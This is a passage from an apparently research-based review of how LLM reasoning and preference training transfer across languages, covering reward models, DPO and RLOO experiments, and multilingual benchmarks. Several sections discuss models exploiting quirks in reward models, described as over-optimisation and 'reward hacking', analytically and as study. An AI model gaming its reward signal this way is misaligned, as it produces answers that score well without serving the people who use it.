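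English was not the best training language, other than the test language itself, for any of the ten test languages. Some of the better sources are related to the test language, as Spanish is to French, but relatedness does not explain why Telugu was the best source for Swahili. A simpler explanation may be that a model trained on English questions and English reasoning is never trained to go from another language into English. The differences between sources were mostly a few points, and Dobler and colleagues ran each setting once. On kinds of puzzle not seen in training, English did about as well as the other sources, and training in the test language was no longer reliably best.

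Swahili and Telugu gained the least from English training data and the most from data in their own language. For Swahili, English was the worst of the ten other languages to train on. Training on all 11 languages raised the Swahili score by only 20.7 points, probably because just one question in 11 was in Swahili.

Training only on Swahili or Telugu also carried a risk. Some already post-trained Qwen3 models became much worse at puzzles involving English words, although they held up in the language they had trained on. Losses in hard mathematics were more widespread. After training in a single language, the 4-billion-parameter version lost an average of 21 points on hard problems in other languages. Training on English questions mostly avoided these losses. English was therefore the safest training language for preserving the models' existing skills, though it was mediocre for transferring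 the trained skill. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model might have limited the damage, but Dobler and colleagues left it out.

### Reasoning in the user's language

A user who reads only Thai cannot check reasoning in English, so developers may want a model to reason in the user's language even if it becomes somewhat less accurate. Early estimates of the loss in accuracy were high. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics in 11 languages. When told to think in a given language, the model did so 46 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the answers right. Starting its reasoning with a sentence in that language raised compliance to 98 percent but cut accuracy to 17 percent. On easy problems, the same method did not reduce this model's accuracy.

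Those models had little or no practice at reasoning in most of the languages. When Dobler and colleagues trained models to reason in those languages, the gap was much smaller. In the training languages, models rewarded for reasoning in English scored an average of 2.8 points higher than those rewarded for reasoning in the user's language, with a range of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The gap was widest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and narrow in French, Chinese, Japanese and German.

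The average excludes some of the hardest cases. A reward can encourage a language only if the model already uses it occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues tried rewarding the user's language only where it appeared in at least 2.5 percent of the model's initial attempts. Some individual results were also far worse than the average. Rewarding Bengali reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter Gemma worse at easy mathematics than before training, while rewarding English reasoning on the same Bengali questions made it substantially better.

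Models trained this way in a single language did not reliably learn to reason in the user's language. When asked a question in a language outside their training, they reasoned in the training language 51 percent of the time and in the user's language 35 percent. German-only training data, for example, was consistent with both "reason in the user's language" and "reason in German", much as InstructGPT's data was consistent with two rules about replies. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently reasoned in the user's language, even when it was Italian, Korean or Portuguese, which were not among the 11.

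## Preference training on English comparisons

When a program can't check the quality of a response, such as a letter of complaint, developers train models on comparisons between responses. Most of the available comparisons are in English. Training on the English comparisons also improves a model's answers in other languages, but the improvement depends heavily on the training method and is smaller than with comparisons in several languages.

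### English comparisons in a multilingual model

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues ran the main experiment at Cohere and reported it in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024). They started with Aya 23 8B, which had instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. The model could already answer a Turkish request in Turkish, so the experiment tests only how well the last stage of tuning carries over, not what happens when every stage is in English.

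They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Two of Cohere's models answered each prompt, and a reward model, instead of human labellers, picked the better answer. One training set was entirely in English. Two others of the same total size were split evenly, one among five languages (English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese) and the other among all 23.

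Dang and colleagues trained Aya on each set with two methods. DPO is *offline* because it uses the fixed pairs. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning, is *online* because the model writes two new answers to each prompt during training and the reward model scores them. When the prompts are all English, the reward model scores only English text.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 instructions per language. It could declare a tie, so a model could win less than half the time and still be better than the original. The table therefore gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

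| Method | Languages of the comparisons | English | All 23 languages | Languages not in the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English | 18.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| DPO | Five | 22.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| DPO | All 23 | 8.0 | 9.9 | – |
| RLOO | English | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| RLOO | Five | 25.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| RLOO | All 23 | 16.0 | 16.0 | – |

After RLOO on English prompts, the average gain in the 22 other languages was about four fifths of the gain in English. After DPO it was about a ninth, a lead of only two points, which could be due to chance. Both fractions are rough because each English figure is based on only 200 instructions and could be off by more than ten points.

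RLOO worked much better with five languages than with English alone. The lead in languages outside the preference data rose from 7.3 points to 19.4, which is too large a difference to be explained by the slightly different set of test languages. English seems to have benefited too, even though the model trained on only a fifth as many English prompts.

DPO came close to a ten-point lead only with all 23 languages, and part of that gain may come from learning to avoid sounding translated rather than from language coverage. In languages other than English, one answer in each pair was a machine translation from English, and the reward model ranked it lower 91 percent of the time. English pairs cannot teach a model to avoid sounding translated.

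### Why a model's own samples might transfer better

The two methods change the model in similar ways. With two samples per prompt, RLOO moves the model's weights in the direction

½ (R₁ − R₂) · ∇[ log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) ]

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, less the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. DPO moves them in the direction

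β · σ(−m) · ∇[ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ]

where m is the preferred response's current lead in implicit reward. Each update makes one response more likely relative to another. One important difference is who wrote the responses. In RLOO the model wrote both, while in this experiment's DPO runs other models did.

If the English answers in a comparison come from two other models, they may differ mainly in phrases that Aya would rarely use. DPO can then reduce its loss by changing the probabilities of those phrases, which may do nothing to Aya's Turkish. Two of Aya's own English answers differ in ways that its Turkish answers also vary, such as whether they give an example or how much detail they include, so a change in these has a better chance of carrying over.

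Online training can also correct new faults that the model develops during training, because they show up in its samples and the reward model can score them lower, whereas DPO's pairs stay the same. With English prompts, however, this works only for faults that appear in English.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly in the Aya experiment, and the two methods differed in other ways. Dang and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing a learning rate ten times as high for RLOO and a much smaller weight on the penalty, so RLOO may simply have changed the model more. The English results don't support this, since DPO's lead in English was larger, but they are the noisiest figures in the table.

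In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) more directly compare a model's own samples with another model's. They had EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt, used a reward model to choose pairs from these, and trained EuroLLM on the pairs with DPO. They then repeated the process with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model. They trained and tested in the same language, so the results bear on the value of a model's own samples rather than on transfer.

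Across seven languages, EuroLLM's own samples raised its average score on reading, knowledge and language tests by 0.7 points, while aya-3B's samples raised it by 0.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the samples matters more than their quality. But without Italian, the average gains were equal. aya-3B is also the smaller model and its answers were probably worse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of source from that of quality.

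They also tried online DPO, which generates new pairs during training, on Danish tasks. It did no better than the original model, while the offline version gained about 0.6 points. This seems to contradict the Aya result, but both studies could be right if a model benefits from training on its own answers, whether or not they are generated during training, because the offline pairs here were also the model's own samples. The Danish experiment covers only one language and uses a different algorithm, so it can't settle the question.

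### Released models before and after tuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested models that other developers had already tuned, at each available stage of tuning. The nine models were two base models (Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B), four chat models built on them, and three intermediate versions with instruction tuning only. The developers had mostly aimed to build English assistants.

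In one test, models picked the right answer to a question about a passage, in nine languages including Arabic, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu. Tuning improved scores in most languages and never lowered them significantly. On a harder test, where models had to extract the answer from the passage, the chat models Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali.

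Ryan and colleagues attribute these differences to the instruction-tuning data. Tülu's developers intended to use only English, but 13.1 percent of their examples, or about 170,000, were in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, which was also part of Starling's data. Only 71 of Tülu's examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's instruction data was 99.9 percent English. These figures fit the explanation, but the models also differ in other ways, and nobody tested it by retraining Tülu without the non-English examples.

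These results reflect both instruction tuning and preference training, so they are weak evidence about preference training alone. Ryan and colleagues could separate the two stages on a test of English dialects, where instruction tuning had a far larger effect than preference training. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. When Mistral was trained into Zephyr, the instruction tuning stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers, so the benefits were uneven even within English.

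The reading tests also measure something different from the win rates in the Aya experiment. A model can give clearer and more complete answers without getting better at finding a date in a paragraph. Aya's scores on multilingual knowledge tests barely changed after preference training in many languages, although GPT-4 Turbo clearly preferred its answers.

### Whose preferences carry over

Each comparison records a particular judge's preference, so if English comparisons make a model more helpful in Arabic, they might also make its Arabic answers reflect the tastes and opinions of English speakers. OpenAI acknowledged this bias in its InstructGPT paper.

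There is some evidence that tuning shifts a model's opinions in this direction. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions on global issues that people in seven countries had answered. For each country they calculated

1 − JSD(P_model, P_country)

where P_model is the model's distribution over the possible answers, P_country is the distribution of answers in that country, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A score of 1 means that they are identical.

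Llama 2's base model agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians, and tuning widened this gap to 4.5 points. The gap between agreement with Americans and with Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model had been 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the chat model was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The other models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States, so the shift was not towards American opinion alone.

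It is less clear that English-speaking annotators caused this. Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the other three chat models. Meta also never released the version of Llama 2 with only instruction tuning, so the gaps above could have come from either stage. The survey questions were in English, so they don't show whether a model that leans towards American opinion in English also does so in Arabic, which is what the objection is about.

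Another of their experiments is evidence against the objection. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.93). Yet the chat model that Starling's developers had trained with this reward model did not reproduce the ranking, and its preferences among countries stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral.

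Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model does not shape opinions on subjects missing from the training prompts. This is plausible, since in reinforcement learning a reward model affects only the kinds of answers it scores. However, they inferred the chat model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to prepared sentences, and it might show different preferences in free conversation. The evidence also comes from only one model. Preference training that included many prompts about politics or family life could have a larger effect.

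The Aya experiment cannot settle the matter, because its test set left out instructions with cultural or geographic references. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is also a problem because it agreed with the reward model on the better answer 87 percent of the time, averaged over the 23 languages. A model trained to score well with the reward model will therefore tend to score well with GPT-4 Turbo, whether or not Turkish or Vietnamese readers prefer its answers. A higher win rate in Turkish shows that the answers came closer to GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, which probably reflects real improvements in quality but could also reflect a preference for a certain style.

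### Building comparisons from the model's stronger English

Several newer methods use English to create comparisons in other languages, so they don't need new human judgements. But most of these studies don't report how well English comparisons alone would have worked.

*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu et al., 2024) uses the fact that a model usually answers best in English to build preference pairs. The model answers the same prompt in English and German, then translates each answer into the other language. For the German prompt, the translated English answer is preferred and the original German answer is rejected. For the English prompt, the original English answer is preferred and the translated German answer is rejected.

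GPT-4 agreed with this automatic ranking only 57 percent of the time in Spanish, but 74 percent in Russian, where Llama 3 8B's own answers were much worse. Two rounds of training, each with 1,000 prompts per language, raised the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 14.7 to 22.2 percent over five languages. Part of the gain came from replying in the wrong language less often, a common fault in Llama 3. But Qwen2 7B, which rarely had this fault, still improved from 16.0 to 21.9 percent.

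The method also helped in Chinese, which was not in the training data, but it helped little in languages where the base model was weak. With low-resource languages in the training data, Llama 3's win rate rose only from 1.0 to 2.1 percent in Swahili and from 1.1 to 4.5 percent in Bengali. Yang and colleagues found that supervised training on translated English answers did less well than their method and made the model worse in English. They did not test preference training on English pairs alone.

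Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, rank four answers to each prompt. For a Korean prompt, the order is a good Korean answer, a good English answer, a bad Korean answer and a bad English answer. Their loss adds up a DPO-style term for each of the six pairs:

Σ Δ_ij · log( 1 + exp( −(s_i − s_j) ) )

Here answer i ranks above answer j, s is the implicit reward, and Δ_ij is the weight on each pair. Another term trains the model to write the good Korean answer.

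They compared this with ordinary DPO on English and target-language pairs. In Swahili and Bengali, ordinary DPO left all three base models worse than instruction tuning alone, with win rates of 25 to 47 percent. The ranking method raised Llama 3's win rate to 62 percent in Swahili and 56 percent in Bengali, although Llama 2 stayed below 50 percent in both. Every method included target-language data. A run on English pairs alone would have shown whether the Swahili and Bengali pairs caused the decline.

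Zhang and colleagues tested CroCo on EuroLLM and included an English-only baseline. CroCo uses a reward model trained on English preferences to score EuroLLM's own answers in each language. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. The table shows how EuroLLM's scores changed after training on English pairs or on pairs in the test language.

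| Test language | English pairs (points) | Pairs in the test language (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues count this as a success for pairs in the test language, which did better than English pairs in four of the six languages. But in German, French and Dutch the difference was 0.4 points or less. Most of the Italian gain came from one knowledge test, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. When Italian was one of seven training languages, the score on that test was 52.4, so the rise may be due to chance. Across the other five languages, the average gain was 0.6 points with English pairs and 0.3 with pairs in the test language.

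On these tests, English pairs worked about as well as pairs in the test language, though neither changed the scores much. CroCo had a clearer effect on open-ended requests. After training on all seven languages together, EuroLLM beat its earlier version in each, with win rates of 54 to 58 percent according to the stronger of two LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues report no English-only result for those requests, where preference training should matter most.

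## Using an English reward model to align another language

A developer with no Turkish comparisons, for example, can also train a reward model on English ones and use its scores to improve a model's Turkish responses. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward model trained on one language usually improved responses in another. For summaries, an English reward model often worked better than one trained on ratings in the target language.

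The method assumes that the reward model can process Turkish and that a response that is good in English is still good when translated into Turkish. Wu and colleagues consider the second assumption safe for most tasks, but not for those that depend on culture.

### The experiment

For each target language, Wu and colleagues tuned a model on supervised examples in that language. They then trained a reward model on human judgements in a source language and used it to score the tuned model's responses in the target language. They used the scores to pick the best of 64 responses per prompt (best-of-n) and for reinforcement learning. They did this for every pairing of source and target language, including those where the two were the same and the reward model was therefore "native".

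| | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | mT5-XL (3.7 billion parameters) | PaLM-2-XXS |
| Languages | English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese | English, Spanish, Russian |
| Human judgements | Good-or-bad ratings of single summaries | Choices between two responses |
| Number in English | 14,031 | 22,076 |
| Number in each other language | 7,679 to 8,741 | 13,714 (Spanish), 2,627 (Russian) |

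Each win rate compares the new responses with those of the supervised model in the same language. PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 judged the responses, and people also judged those in English and Spanish. Wu and colleagues also checked how the target-language reward model scored the new responses. Reinforcement learning barely helped with dialogue, as the dataset's creators had also found, so the dialogue results below are for best-of-n.

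People preferred the new responses in every pairing they judged, though sometimes by a narrow margin. The table shows the new responses' win rates for the English and Spanish reward models.

| Task and method | Language of the responses | English reward model (%) | Spanish reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | English | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| Summaries, best-of-n | Spanish | 67.4 | 69.0 |
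| Summaries, reinforcement learning | English | 61.4 | 58.7 |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | English | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | Spanish | 52.0 | 56.4 |

The highest figure, 71.4 percent, is for a Spanish reward model choosing English responses. In the more useful direction, from English to Spanish, the summaries clearly improved, but the dialogue result of 52.0 percent does not show improvement. The LLM judges rated the same Spanish dialogue higher, at 65 percent for PaLM-2-L and 58 percent for GPT-4. People judged only about 100 examples per pairing for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning, so the human figures could be off by about 10 and 6 points respectively. They are too imprecise to show whether the English or the Spanish reward model was better in any row.

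### Translating the reward data instead

A developer could also translate the English ratings into the target language and train a reward model on the translations. Wu and colleagues compared this with using the original reward model directly. Over all 30 pairs of different languages, best-of-n summaries judged by PaLM-2-L had an average win rate of 58.8 percent with the original reward models and 57.5 percent with those trained on translations.

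This difference is small on average but larger for English. The five pairs with English as the source account for about three quarters of the advantage and are shown here with the native reward models for comparison.

| Language of the summaries | English reward model (%) | Reward model trained on translated English ratings (%) | Native reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
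| Spanish | 66.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Russian | 70.7 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Turkish | 67.2 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| Vietnamese | 63.1 | 53.1 | 58.0 |

A single English reward model did best in all five languages. Translation may do harm because it changes the summaries but not their ratings. For example, a clumsy English summary might read well once translated into German but keep its bad rating.

Translating responses into English before scoring them can be worse still. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the implicit reward of a Llama 3 8B model, trained with DPO on English comparisons, to score answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. On 100 pairs of answers per language, the reward agreed with GPT-4o 56 percent of the time when it scored each answer with its original prompt, and 47 percent when the model first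 translated the answer into English. Training on the scores from the translated answers made the model worse in all four languages.

The best method paired the answer, in its own language, with the English version of the prompt and an instruction to reply in the answer's language. This raised agreement to 65 percent, though the comparison somewhat favours this method because it also selected the test pairs. Still, two rounds of training with it raised the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across languages, including English, from 13.7 to 26.4 percent.

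### Why a foreign reward model can beat a native one

Surprisingly, an English reward model can choose better Turkish summaries than one trained on Turkish ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tuned model can exploit quirks in a native reward model. Suppose the good summaries in the Turkish ratings often contain a certain word. The Turkish reward model may learn to reward that word, and a Turkish model trained on its scores will then overuse it. An English reward model may have a similar quirk about an English word, but Turkish summaries rarely contain that word.

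This would be a case of *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses eventually falls, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it. Wu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all of them weak:

- **Scores from the native reward model.** Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the target-language reward model did the evaluating than when an LLM judge did. For best-of-n this is unavoidable. The native method returns the response that the evaluator itself scores highest, so no other choice can beat it.
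- **The results with translated ratings.** Translated ratings carry the same preferences as the originals but put them in the target language, where the model can exploit quirks about words. They did work less well, but translation errors could explain this too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Word counts.** Wu and colleagues tried to predict each reward model's scores from nothing but the words in a summary. Word counts explained 65 percent of the variation in scores when the reward model was native and 63 percent when it was foreign. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny, and it means that a foreign reward model's scores depend on the words in a summary almost as much as a native one's do.

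A simpler explanation is that some of the reward models were better than others, whatever language they were scoring. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, a foreign reward model beat the native one in 17 of the 30 best-of-n pairs for summaries. If the six reward models ranked in the same order in every language, the best one would beat the other five in their own languages, the next would beat four, and so on, for a total of 15. The results fit this pattern at both ends of the ranking. No foreign reward model beat the English one at choosing English summaries, and every foreign one beat the Russian one at choosing Russian summaries. Averaged over all six languages, native reward models had a win rate of 58.7 percent and foreign ones 58.8 percent. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 58.6 and 58.4 percent.

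On average, reward models trained in a different language were neither better nor worse than those trained in the target language. English was the best source for best-of-n, probably in part because it had far more ratings, though the amount of data does not explain the order of the other languages. Wu and colleagues suggest that the English ratings may also have been higher quality.

The lack of a native advantage still needs explaining, because native reward models matched human ratings 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for foreign ones. Exploitable quirks could have cancelled out the benefit of this extra accuracy, but some of it may never have been useful for choosing summaries. Raters approved of a different share of summaries in each language, and a native reward model can score better on the accuracy test by learning that share.

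### Signs of over-optimisation

Another of Wu and colleagues' analyses fits poorly with their explanation. They measured how far reinforcement learning had moved each model from its supervised version, using the average log-ratio that appears in the training penalty. Models that had moved further did not have clearly lower or higher win rates, so Wu and colleagues concluded that they saw no over-optimisation. If that is right, over-optimisation cannot have held the native reward models back. But the analysis compared finished models in different languages. A better test would track one model's quality during training, once with a native reward model and once with a foreign one.

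A reward model's preference for long answers can carry over to another language, even if its quirks about particular words do not. Wu and colleagues' dialogue reward models made the same choice as a simple length rule in 73 percent of cases, when their accuracy alone would predict 57 percent. Yang and colleagues had to subtract a length penalty from their English-derived reward. Without it, answers after the first round of training were 22 percent longer, and the length-adjusted win rate was 14.3 percent instead of 16.5 percent. Even with the penalty, answers grew by a third over two rounds, and the length-adjusted win rate rose by 6 points, about half the unadjusted gain of 12.7 points.

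Zhang and colleagues also blame over-optimisation for the failure of online DPO in their Danish experiment. They think the model exploited the biases of its English-trained reward model. If they are right, using a reward model from another language does not prevent over-optimisation. But the online version also had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from, compared with 64 offline, and they describe the result as only suggestive.

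### Accuracy barely predicted usefulness

The reward models were not very accurate even in their own languages. For summaries, accuracy ranged from 61 to 73 percent across all 36 pairings. Always predicting the most common rating would have been 53 percent accurate in German and 68 percent in Vietnamese. In dialogue, the length rule sometimes did better than the reward models. Even so, the reward models were about as accurate as one person is at predicting another's choice.

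It is more puzzling that the more accurate reward models were not more useful. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by the accuracy of their reward models and by the win rates they produced. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship) was only 0.1. The English reward model had the second-lowest accuracy in its own language but produced the highest best-of-n win rates in all six languages, as judged by PaLM-2-L.

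Accuracy predicts results much better in other studies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on English data with different shares of the labels deliberately reversed. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports an ordinary correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-n results for 113 reward models. The reward models in both studies ranged from poor to good. But Wu and colleagues' six were within about nine points of each other for any one target language, so chance could easily have changed their order.

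Their accuracy test for summaries also measured whether the reward model correctly labelled single summaries of many different documents as good or bad, which best-of-n does not require. Best-of-n only requires the model to rank summaries of the same document, and an English reward model can do that even if it scores every Vietnamese summary too low.

For reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the *reward variance*, which is how much the scores differ among responses that the model is likely to write:

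Var[r] = ½ · E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ]

where y and y′ are two responses sampled from the model. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

Var[r]^(−1/3)

when the variance is small. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score will therefore train a model very slowly. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores produced less improvement than several that were right only about 60 to 65 percent of the time on the model's own responses.

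Reward variance also depends on the model being trained, so the best reward model for one model may be a poor choice for another. This could partly explain why the best source language changed with the method. In Wu and colleagues' results, the Vietnamese reward model was one of the worst for best-of-n, but with reinforcement learning, GPT-4 rated it the best source for all five other languages. But nobody has measured the reward variance in these experiments. Reward variance also cannot explain the low correlation for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

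Wu and colleagues looked for other ways to predict which source language would work best. The amount of pretraining text did not predict the results, and neither did any of 123 grammatical and phonetic features once they corrected for testing so many. They advise choosing a source that has worked well for other target languages, which usually means English. Training one reward model on both English and German ratings changed win rates by at most one percentage point compared with training on English alone.

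### When the supervised examples are also missing

All these experiments began with a model tuned on supervised examples in the target language. A developer who has only English data would have to translate the examples too. Wu and colleagues tested this for summarization and found that using translated examples could make the summaries much worse.

Turkish is a typical case for best-of-n. When the model was tuned on real Turkish examples, selecting responses with the English reward model gave a win rate of 67.2 percent. When it was tuned on examples translated from English, the win rate was 47.1 percent, so the best of 64 responses was slightly worse than a single response from the model tuned on real Turkish data. Wu and colleagues then translated the Turkish examples into English and back, which added translation errors but kept the original content, and the win rate recovered to 61.7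 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from differences between the English and Turkish datasets, such as the proportions of news stories and how-to articles.

The table shows the results for reinforcement learning, and for best-of-n when all the data came from WikiLingua, a collection of how-to articles in every language tested. The reward model was always English, and PaLM-2-L was the judge.

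| Target language | Reinforcement learning, real examples (%) | Reinforcement learning, translated examples (%) | Best-of-n on how-to articles, real examples (%) | Best-of-n on how-to articles, translated examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 55.9 | 28.8 | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| Spanish | 58.5 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| Russian | 52.6 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 60.3 |
| Turkish | 54.8 | 59.6 | 47.4 | 37.1 |
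| Vietnamese | 56.6 | 51.9 | 66.4 | 67.6 |

Reinforcement learning worked well with translated examples in every language except German. This makes sense because, unlike best-of-n, it can change how the model writes. Wu and colleagues attribute the German collapse to training settings that they did not adjust for each language pair. Three of the five runs from another language into English failed in the same way. A developer who cannot evaluate the target language might not notice such a failure.

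### Newer models and weaker languages

Wu and colleagues used base models released between 2020 and 2023 and tested no low-resource languages. Best-of-n has since worked with stronger models. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) used two reward models trained only on English preferences to choose among responses from Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse. They tested nine languages, including Hindi, Punjabi, Telugu and Turkish, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

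The better reward model had only 2 billion parameters. When it chose the best of 100 responses, every model's win rate against a single response exceeded its loss rate by more than 20 percentage points, and the margin was over 35 points for both sizes of Llama 3. Most of the benefit came from the first 25 responses. These averages include English, and there was no native reward model for comparison.

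Choosing the response to which an ordinary language model assigned the highest probability also helped with open-ended requests, so some of the gain may come from avoiding clumsy text. But on translated programming and mathematics prompts, only the reward models consistently helped. Reward models trained on English preference data therefore seem to score answers in other languages on content as well as fluency.

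The evidence for lower-resource languages is more mixed. Yang and colleagues' method raised win rates against GPT-4 Turbo from 14.2 to 29.6 percent in Thai and from 4.4 to 14.1 percent in Bengali, but only from 3.4 to 6.3 percent in Swahili. These figures are not adjusted for length. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh with the same English-trained reward model, and the trained model beat its earlier version in all four. EuroLLM was built for European languages, so this result may not apply to languages that the base model handles badly.

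Reward models trained on several languages may still be better for some tasks. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) studied reward models that score each step of a solution, in 11 languages. Models trained on many languages did better than models trained on only one, even when that was the target language.

None of these experiments properly tests the assumption that a good answer is equally good in every language. Summaries are an easy case, because accuracy and coverage mean much the same in Turkish as in English. Advice about a wedding or a family dispute could be harder. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to train a Llama 3.1 model on cultural preferences in several languages, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reward model. The rewards fell during training and the model's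 outputs became more random. The paper calls this reward hacking, but a model exploiting its reward model should have received higher rewards, so the training may instead have been unstable.

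## How accurately English reward models judge other languages

Reward models trained on English preferences judge answers in other languages less accurately than English answers, but often more accurately than reward models trained on translations of the same preferences into the target language. Both findings come from tests that measure accuracy as how often a reward model scores a good answer above a bad answer to the same prompt, so guessing gives 50 percent.

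### English preferences compared with translated ones

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained separate reward models on the English data and each translation, starting from two 3-billion-parameter multilingual chat models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They tested the reward models on the original and translated versions of RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 English pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

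| Language of the test | Llama trained on English (%) | Llama trained on the test language (%) | Qwen trained on English (%) | Qwen trained on the test language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0 | – | 86.8 | – |
| Spanish | 79.3 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Italian | 79.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Korean | 71.6 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Chinese | 70.2 | 65.6 | 72.2 | 69.4 |

Models trained on English data scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points, but these models scored 8 to 20 points lower on tests in other languages than on tests in English. The first result compares training data and the second compares test languages, so English can be the best data available for building a Korean reward model even if that model is still much worse in Korean than in English.

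About three quarters of the average lead came from reasoning, which in RewardBench means programming and mathematics. The English-trained models' lead in this category ranged from 3 points (Qwen in Italian) to 27 points (Llama in Chinese). In the other three categories, the lead averaged 1.5 points. In Chinese chat, the English-trained models scored lower than those trained on data translated into Chinese, by 14 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Both English-trained models judged fewer than 60 percent of these pairs correctly.

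The lead almost disappeared with the larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The English-trained version ranged from 0.9 points behind the target-language version in Spanish to 1.1 points ahead in Chinese. The Spanish-trained version averaged 77 percent accuracy over the four languages, against 76 percent for the English-trained one, and was the best of the five at judging Chinese. At this size, Spanish worked about as well as English, which Hong and colleagues call a "lingua franca" for reward models.

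### What translation does to the comparison

Only the English reward models were trained on original text. The others were trained on machine translations that kept the original English labels, even where translation had changed which answer was better. (For more than half of the pairs, the label came from another reward model.) The experiment therefore shows that original English data works better than translated data, but not how it would compare with Koreans' own preferences between Korean answers. Wu and colleagues did have real ratings in each language, and in their summarisation experiment foreign reward models were about as useful as native ones, so English's good results are probably not just an effect of translation.

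The reasoning results look especially suspicious. Llama trained on the Chinese data judged 87 percent of the English reasoning pairs correctly but only 53 percent of the Chinese ones, so it had evidently learned to judge code and mathematics in English but not in Chinese, the language of its training data. The English-trained Llama scored 79 percent on the same Chinese test, which shows that the test was doable. Translation may have garbled some of the code and formulas in the training pairs, which would have misled the model about Chinese text in particular, but nobody has checked this.

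The translated tests may also exaggerate how much less accurate reward models are outside English. Each reward model trained on translated data scored 6 to 15 points higher on the English test than on the test in its own training language, so a lack of training data in the target language cannot explain the whole gap. Either the base models are weaker outside English, or translation made the tests harder.

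Both are probably true. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) made its own translation of RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed items that translate badly, such as requests for English rhymes. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy as an LLM judge on the two translations.

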